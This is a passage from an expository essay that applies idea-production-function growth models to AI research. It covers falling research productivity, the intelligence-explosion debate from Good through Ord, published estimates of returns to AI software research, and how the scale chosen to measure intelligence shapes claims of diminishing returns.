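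The timing of the decline limits how much markets can explain. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. It fell about 24-fold by the 1980s and only 1.7-fold after that. The evidence on patents begins in 1977, and the evidence on lagging firms mainly concerns the years after 1980. Worse markets could therefore account for all of the recent decline without explaining the much larger one before it. They also can't explain the history of chips, because transistor density is a physical measurement that doesn't depend on which firms gain customers.

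Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's ideas. The largest firms produce about 70% of breakthrough patents and may have become better at keeping rivals from using what they know. If so, a laboratory would be as productive as before, but each discovery would raise output at fewer firms. That would be a market failure. Some of the same decline could also arise if newer ideas were less useful outside the firm that found them, and patent counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

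The evidence as a whole supports a positive β for the economy, though probably one well below 3.4. The economy-wide decline is too large and has gone on too long for poor markets or less able researchers to explain all of it, and the chip industry shows a clear decline that does not depend on market conditions. It is uncertain how far below 3.4 β is, because nobody has yet combined the corrections for ability, rivalry and spillovers in a single estimate.

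### What follows for artificial researchers

These explanations have different consequences if AI systems come to do the work of very many able researchers. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a US think tank, the work of Bloom and colleagues implies that adding researchers is exactly what is needed for rapid growth. That is true of the near future. With λ at one, a thousandfold increase in research effort would at first make technology grow a thousand times as fast. But if effort then grew no faster than it had before, the lasting gain would depend on β:

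| β | Eventual level of technology after a thousandfold rise in effort (without it = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 58 |

The rows differ only in Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability, which is appropriate if the artificial researchers are identical copies. Both figures would be lower if the new researchers duplicated one another's work, and both extrapolate far beyond the 23-fold increase in the historical data.

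If markets are the main obstacle, the same researchers would produce many more inventions but much less growth. Patenting firms' sales grew by 6% from 2012 to 2017, and Fort and colleagues estimate that growth in patents accounted for about 2 percentage points of this growth. Doubling the patent contribution, with everything else unchanged, would have raised sales growth to 8%. AI could also help firms adopt inventions and enter new markets, but that would ease a constraint other than the shortage of researchers. If firms compete strongly, part of the extra research would go into replacing competitors' products sooner, so firms could have good reasons to buy it even if the economy gained little.

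The economy-wide value of β is also an average over very different kinds of research. β was 0.2 for chip density and as high as 7.2 for corn, so a large supply of artificial researchers could transform some technologies while barely speeding up others.

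## When AI research produces more AI researchers

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would set off a chain of improvements. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013) remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned the word "unquestionably".

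The doubt is about how much each machine improves on its designer. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better. If every later machine also improves on its designer by 10%, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, every successor is less than 22% better than the first machine. Good's argument allows both outcomes, because every machine designs a better one in both cases.

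Good's argument therefore also needed a premise about returns. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed one, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Economists have since framed the question of returns in terms of the idea production function.

### From better software to more researchers

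In the growth models so far, research effort R depended on population and budgets. If AI systems do the research, R also depends on how good the AI is. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers of a given ability a developer can run on given hardware, and let C stand for the developer's computing power. Then

R = C × A

A developer whose chips can run 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 on the same chips once the software is twice as efficient. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

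dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now makes the next improvement harder to find (the −β in the exponent), but it also supplies more researchers to look for it (the λ). With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Forecasters usually measure the returns to software research by a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so if r is above one, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

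The table assumes that λ is one and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.5 (β = 2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
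| Tenth | 512 years | 12 months | 16 days |

When r is 2, any number of later doublings can fit into the first 41 months, so efficiency becomes infinite at that point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use such models think the equation may accurately describe a long stretch of progress before some limit makes it fail.

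When r is 0.5, the feedback still helps. Efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year and reaches 11 times its initial level after ten years. If the developer had kept the number of AI researchers constant, efficiency would have reached only 4.6 times its initial level.

The earlier finding that growth accelerates only if β is negative applies when research effort is constant, so that the exponent on A is 1−β. The feedback adds λ to the exponent, so growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.5, the same as with a fixed number of researchers and β at −0.5.

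Human history contains a slower version of this loop. Better farming fed more people, who found more improvements. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because better technology then no longer produced more researchers. A developer with better AI software, however, can run more AI researchers at once.

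The derivation covers growth in the number of researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use their discoveries to make AI systems more intelligent. But the derivation also leaves out tasks that AI cannot do and the computing power that experiments need, and both omissions make it too optimistic.

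### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the issue as the returns on using thought to improve thinking. He illustrated it with the first nuclear pile, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In the Chicago pile, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

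Yudkowsky calls the case where k is below one an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose w units of thinking improve a system by only log(w). Then 1,000 units improve it by about 6.91, and reinvesting those 6.91 units raises the total by less than 0.01.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against this. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the fossil record gives no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last. If natural selection, which has no foresight, could keep improving brains at a fairly steady pace, designers who become smarter as they go should speed up.

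The evidence counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is weaker evidence about returns, because nobody has a unit for measuring improvements in prehistoric minds. Yudkowsky also grants that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. This increase could have hidden diminishing returns, as the growing number of researchers did in the chip industry.

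Yudkowsky also uses Moore's law as a simplified illustration, not a forecast. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then move onto the computers, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that takes four and a half. Speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the idea production function. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.2 for chip density, the doublings take about 18, 10 and 6 months, and the time to infinite speed rises only to 42 months.

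The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on blogs in 2008, distrusted this kind of reasoning. He thought people can easily invent abstractions about the distant future, and should first show that these work on familiar cases. He preferred to compare AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. He used the timing and size of these transitions to estimate that the next one would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

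Hanson therefore did not expect diminishing returns to prevent a dramatic change, since the world economy now takes about 15 years to double. The disagreement was whether growth would settle at a new rate across the whole economy or keep accelerating, perhaps within a single project. One reason he doubted sudden jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that most innovation consists of many small improvements.

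Yudkowsky replied that the forecast depends on which comparison is chosen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the coming change with Moore's law, and someone else compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's model of the future economy increased the number of human-level minds without making them faster, larger or better designed. He argued that these improvements should matter more than numbers, because no quantity of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

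Each made a good criticism of the other's method. Four transitions are too few to estimate a doubling time to within a factor of four, and nobody in 2013 had measured anything like k for AI research. Estimates of r partly meet Hanson's demand, because they come from data on past research.

### Why science has not exploded

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, because scientists turn discoveries into instruments, computers and methods that they use to make more discoveries. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years. He attributed this to obstacles that grow with a field, such as fewer easy discoveries, longer training and the difficulty of coordinating more people.

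One answer is that the feedback loop in science has been weak, because better instruments help scientists without adding to their number. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved time for researchers, including Xerox's own engineers, so it helped to develop later photocopiers. But if those engineers had spent 1% of their time copying documents by hand, even a perfect copier could have given them only a one-time gain in output of about 1%. An AI system that can do all of a researcher's work has no such limit.

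Some of Chollet's obstacles would still affect AI. Easy discoveries run out for any researcher, and millions of AI researchers might coordinate badly. Long training would be less of an obstacle, because a developer can copy a trained system. The record of science therefore supports a positive β and perhaps a λ below one, but it cannot show that λ is below β. Chollet's comparison of the two half-centuries is also only an impression, since physicists have no agreed unit of progress.

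### The argument from falling research productivity

The philosopher David Thorstad drew more directly on Bloom and colleagues' measurements in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). If good ideas keep getting harder to find, each improvement in AI will take more work than the last. Thorstad argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion had not shown why AI would be an exception. One of his examples of ideas getting harder to find was Moore's law, which takes more and more researchers to sustain.

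This is good evidence for a positive β, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Chips are a poor example for Thorstad because, with λ at one, their β of 0.2 implies an r of about 5, which means density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to chip density, it would have grown about five times as fast as needed to keep density growing at the same rate.

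Thorstad's argument is much stronger for technology as a whole, where a β of 3.1 gives an r of about 0.3. At that value, growth would fade if the number of researchers rose only in proportion to technological progress. Estimates of r for AI software, the case that matters most here, are closer to one, and their uncertainty ranges include values both above and below one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that an artificial research workforce could grow much faster than a human one. If AI did all AI research, software improvements at their current pace would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Falling productivity per researcher slowed growth in the past partly because the supply of researchers rose so slowly.

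### A surge without an explosion

Progress can speed up greatly even if r is below one. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case with no self-sustaining software loop, in which developers keep adding chips and improving their algorithms after AI matches human research capacity. Research effort then grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. With their preferred values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, r is only 0.31, but in their model that decade still brings about three centuries of ordinary technological progress.

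The same can happen within AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so research effort might rise about a thousandfold. If software efficiency had been improving at 100% a year before this, and λ is 1 and β is 2 (so r is 0.5), it would double ten times in the first year and only once in the second.

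The surge would still occur if researchers duplicated some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and β at one, r is still 0.5. A thousandfold increase in researchers would raise the initial pace only about 32-fold, but efficiency would still double about eight times in the first year. Both calculations assume that the new researchers have enough computing power for experiments.

Someone who expects r to be below one has good reason to doubt an explosion, but no good reason to expect a calm transition. The value of r determines whether the pace eventually rises or falls, but the size of the initial jump depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. The eventual gain depends on both r and the initial jump.

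### Several kinds of research at once

AI can also help to design chips, and better chips allow developers to run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in each sector can make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological ones. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

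A version with two sectors shows why the loops add up. Suppose the amount of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and that AI does a share f of the tasks in both kinds of research. Assume also that doubling AI labour raises research effort by f doublings. This extra effort produces f × r_S doublings of software efficiency and f × r_H doublings of chip performance, where r_S and r_H are the returns in each field. Because AI labour is the product of the two, it doubles f × (r_S + r_H) times. Progress accelerates if

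f × (r_S + r_H) > 1

The two fields can sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. If r is 0.6 in both and AI does all the research, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Partial automation can also be enough to accelerate progress. Suppose r is 5 for hardware, as the history of chip density implies, and software does not improve. By the simple rule, progress then accelerates once AI does more than one-fifth of hardware research. If AI also does the same share of software research, and r is 1 for software, the threshold falls to one-sixth. Feedback loops through other sectors and the wider economy would lower it further. These thresholds are low mainly because returns to hardware research have been so high.

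The thresholds do not apply to software research alone. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Under the simple rule for software alone, 26% would be enough only if r were about 4. If r were 1.2, AI would have to do 83% of the research.

Progress may also speed up only slowly after crossing a threshold. Suppose AI does 22% of hardware research, slightly more than the 20% needed, and chip performance doubles in the first two years. With λ at one and β at 0.2, each doubling takes about 1.4% less time than the one before, so it would take about 70 years for the doubling time to fall to one year.

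In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The condition matters because the simple rule assumes that a fixed share of human tasks slows research but never stops it.

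Physical production could add another feedback loop. Forethought argues that if robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes the returns greater than one. Its researchers put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from software alone, 75% from software and chip design together, and 90% if AI and robots also do the manufacturing. They call these figures very rough and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

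### How long each improvement takes

In all these equations, improvements feed back into research continuously. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute, and a training run can take three months or more. New chips may take years, because manufacturers have to build or refit factories.

The Chicago pile shows how much such delays can matter. About 0.6% of its neutrons appeared late, from the slow decay of fission products, and without them k would have been slightly below one. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Each cycle would have produced the same return in much less time.

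Ord works out what this means for AI by treating progress as a series of separate cycles. Let T_n be the duration of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. AI capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these hold:

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

If the lengths of the research cycles add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has a ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. If the lengths have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and capability exceeds every level before then.

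For example, if cycles take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit within 24 months. Even if each adds just one unit of capability, capability becomes infinite by then. If no cycle can take less than three months, there are at most four a year, and capability stays finite however large the gains are.

Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months, the first four last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and later ones get arbitrarily short, but the total duration is infinite.

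Ord's result changes the earlier example in which r was 2. Applying the same equation in fixed three-month steps, so that each improvement starts to help only when the next step begins, gives these levels of software efficiency:

| Time | Continuous feedback | Three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 2 | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 36 months | 68 | 15 |
| 41 months | infinite | below 41 |
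| 48 months | | 177 |
| 60 months | | about 380,000 |

The fixed cycle keeps capability from becoming infinite in finite time and delays the fastest growth by more than a year, but it does not make progress slow, since growth still accelerates at every step. Whether capability ever becomes infinite can also be a poor guide to how fast it grows. With cycles of 12/n months, capability never becomes infinite in finite time, yet more than 12,000 cycles fit into the first ten years. If the nth cycle instead takes 12/n^1.01 months, capability can become infinite, but only after about a century.

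For the same reason, rising growth rates do not show that growth will become infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the system would outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will become infinite, because both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens in all later cycles.

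Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten cycles towards zero. They can redesign some parts of an AI system in seconds, such as the software that lets a model use tools, but improvements to those parts would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. Automation could plausibly shorten the cycles and accelerate growth until the cycles reach a minimum length. If each cycle still improves capability by a constant percentage, growth would then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate until some other limit slows it.

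That path resembles Hanson's transition to a faster steady rate more than Yudkowsky's continuing acceleration, although Ord bases it on the length of the cycles, not on economic history. Such a transition could still be very disruptive. If automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, developers would make a decade's worth of progress every year.

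## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

To judge whether r is above the threshold of one, forecasters estimate it from the record of human research. The simplest method uses the long-run growth rate in the idea production function, g_A = λ × g_R / β, which rearranges to

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, it multiplies by about 2.5 annually. If research effort grows at 0.86, it multiplies by about 2.4. Then r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that value, effort must grow about 1.9-fold each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. If AI did the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the research effort, which is slightly more than required.

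### When the simple ratio misleads

The ratio is reliable only if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. A young field can improve quickly even if nobody joins it. The growth rate of effort is then zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true value of r.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day, which grew by 23% a year. Efficiency, meaning how little computing the program needs to play at a given strength, grew by 55% a year, so the simple ratio is 2.4. But when they fitted the whole idea production function to 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, they estimated r at only 0.83. The 95% range is about 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or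 below one, even with such unusually detailed data. Tests are also more like experiments than researchers, so the result may not apply to extra AI labour.

### The published estimates

Most fields of AI have no such record. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, with the computing needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and gave more weight to those that fitted the data. The resulting median was 1.44. The same method gave medians of 1.58 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.08 for linear programming and 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

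Three later studies built on this approach. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted the evidence for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) added an estimate for language models, using published papers to measure effort.

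| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

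Most of the central estimates are above one, but they are not independent, so their agreement adds little confidence. The two vision estimates use the same kind of data and the same method, and Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden also based their range partly on judgement. It implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first, but they warn readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

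### How software compares with chips and the whole economy

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got a β of 1.01 and a λ of 1.40. This puts the idea difficulty of AI software between that of chips and that of the whole economy:

| Field | β | λ | r | Fall in percentage growth from the same effort after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
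| Chip density | 0.2 | 1 (assumed) | 5 | 13% |
| Computer chess | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 28% |
| AI software | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 50% |
| US economy | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 | 88% |

A low β does not guarantee a high r. The difficulty of finding improvements rose more slowly for the chess program than for AI software, but extra effort also sped up its progress much less.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and attribute it to limited data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more accurate than either number alone. This is reasonable, because steady growth in effort and efficiency is enough to estimate the ratio but not the separate numbers.

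The separate values still affect the speed of an explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that with these averages, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, this would take about 44 months.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

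All these estimates treat AI researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks, so it includes doing the same task better. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one.

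If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do hold research back. Even with unlimited AI labour on the other tasks, research output cannot exceed

output of the human researchers alone × (1 / human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's main value of σ, 0.61, the limit is about six times human output when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. A developer with 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 10,000 more never gets more than the output of 11,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth eventually slows.

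A lasting acceleration therefore needs both of these ratios to be above one:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The first is r, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. The smaller of the two numbers determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

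### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Tadepalli combined four growth rates for efficiency. The first, which has half the weight, comes from the falling price of running publicly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. The other three concern training. The last column gives the efficiency returns that each rate would imply by itself if research effort grew at 0.86 a year.

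| What the estimate measures | Growth rate | Weight | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022, grew at a rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives the 1.07 in the opening example.

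Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred capability from the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the length of task that leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

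The next step is to convert longer tasks into a larger share of the work. In METR's set of tasks, the share of work-hours in tasks longer than T hours falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31) once T is above four. Each doubling of the length that AI can handle then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Software progress alone shrinks the human-only share at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year, and

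capability returns = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

This estimate is well above one, but it depends on two uncertain inputs. Only 15 tasks in the sample were longer than four hours, and including tasks over one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52. Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers, so Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. With the lower exponent, capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead, so that tasks cannot replace one another at all, has a similar effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5.

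### What the simulation shows

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli simulated 200,000 cases, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of cases. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

The figure of 49% is the share of cases drawn from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and it changes with those choices. For example, dropping the lowest efficiency estimate and rescaling the other weights would raise the share of cases that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%. The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, which would also have to account for three things the model leaves out: computing for experiments, AI with better research judgement than any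 human, and the full automation of research.

The simulation is more useful for identifying which measurement matters most. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in the outcome (explosion or no explosion). Knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency growth combines with them.

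Efficiency growth matters so much because its range is wide, from 0.42 to 2.02, and the central estimate of efficiency returns is almost exactly at the threshold. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Growth in task length explains almost none of the variance, because capability returns usually stay above one across its range.

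### Who counts as a researcher

The staff of leading AI companies are only some of the people whose work improves AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of modern language models that owes much to research on computer vision. Counting papers on language models has the same weakness. The choice of measure can change r several times over, even with efficiency growth fixed at 0.92:

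| Measure of research effort | Growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power combined | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The second measure includes more of the people whose ideas the leading companies use. But it counts them all equally, and many outside ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models. The best measure is probably between the first two, which would put r above 1.07 if growth in computing power had contributed nothing.

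But computing power probably did contribute. The third measure counts it as part of research effort and gives it a weight of two-thirds, because that is roughly its share of research spending. If labour and computing power combine in the way these weights imply, and computing power then stays fixed, only labour's one-third share still counts. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide all their estimates by three, bringing them below one.

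### Software gains that depend on more computing

Growth in computing power can also distort the measure of efficiency. Some software improvements help large models much more than small ones, so they look more valuable as developers train larger models. One study that Tadepalli cites accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 does not depend on scale. The growth rate of 0.09 comes from that smaller factor.

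Chan and colleagues conclude that such effects bias estimates of r upwards when they are applied to a period in which computing power is fixed. But the figure of 0.09 is probably too pessimistic, because a developer that already has a lot of computing power could still discover and use methods that work only at that scale.

Other omissions make r too low. Most estimates cover only the main training stage, leaving out later training and the software that lets a model use tools. Most also use the cost of training, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of running AI. The running cost determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. Tadepalli's main figure measures running costs, but it covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

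### Short records and future returns

Longer records would not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 years of Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, in which productivity and research effort rise almost in step. Those 67 years contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on growth. The good reasons to reject that possibility come from outside the data.

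Past returns may also be a poor guide to future ones. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below one, because computation has physical limits.

Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecast that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero when software can improve no further. They guess that this limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of those factors of ten, when efficiency has risen between tenfold and about 460-fold. Progress would then stop accelerating, although it would be at its fastest and would take time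 to slow down.

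## How the scale used to measure intelligence changes the answer

Most estimates of r measure progress by efficiency, whose natural unit is the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. But people who say that AI has diminishing returns often mean that each addition of computing power makes a system only slightly more intelligent. That claim needs a unit of intelligence, and nobody has found one that others accept.

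### Why "diminishing" needs a unit

On the square-root farm, each worker adds fewer bushels than the one before. If the farmer recorded the square of the harvest instead, every worker would add exactly 10,000, and returns would look constant. The farmer has good reason to reject this scale, because two bushels feed twice as many people as one and sell for twice as much, while the squared figure is four times as large.

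Intelligence has no standard unit like the bushel for grain. Ord points out that people disagree about what to measure. Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so a system that reached the same ability from less data would count as more intelligent. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, the ranking would not measure how far apart they are. Many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking, and the same progress can show diminishing returns on one set and increasing returns on another.

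Observable quantities are easier to ask about than intelligence itself. People often confuse three relationships: how test scores rise with resources, how the tasks a system can complete change with its scores, and how economic value rises with completed tasks. These relationships can have different curves, so diminishing returns in test scores do not imply diminishing returns in economic value.

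### Chess ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are logarithms of odds. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose there are no draws, and a program starts level with an opponent whose rating stays the same, then gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
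| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |

The program's rating rises steadily and its odds of winning grow exponentially, but the yearly gain in its share of games won shrinks from 14 percentage points to six. All three descriptions are true, and which one matters depends on what the program is for. If its owner earns a fixed prize for each win, the share of games won matters, and returns diminish. If one loss ends a tournament, the odds matter more, because they equal the average number of games the program wins before its first loss.

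### From computing power to test scores

The best-known evidence on resources and scores comes from scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes this one from a 2020 OpenAI study:

test loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

One formula for language models makes the loss proportional to C^-0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much as the model before, which by this formula would lower the loss by only 19%. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed by about a factor of three each year, but Forethought argues that they do not improve the exponent.

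These are diminishing returns on a very large scale, but no fixed input causes them the way a fixed amount of land does on a farm. Developers who use more computing power usually also train larger models on more text.

The apparent size of the gains also depends on the scale. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), so when it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from 0.25% to 5%. A millionfold increase in computing power can therefore be described as halving the loss or as multiplying that probability by 20. Returns diminish on both scales, but neither measures how much more useful the model has become.

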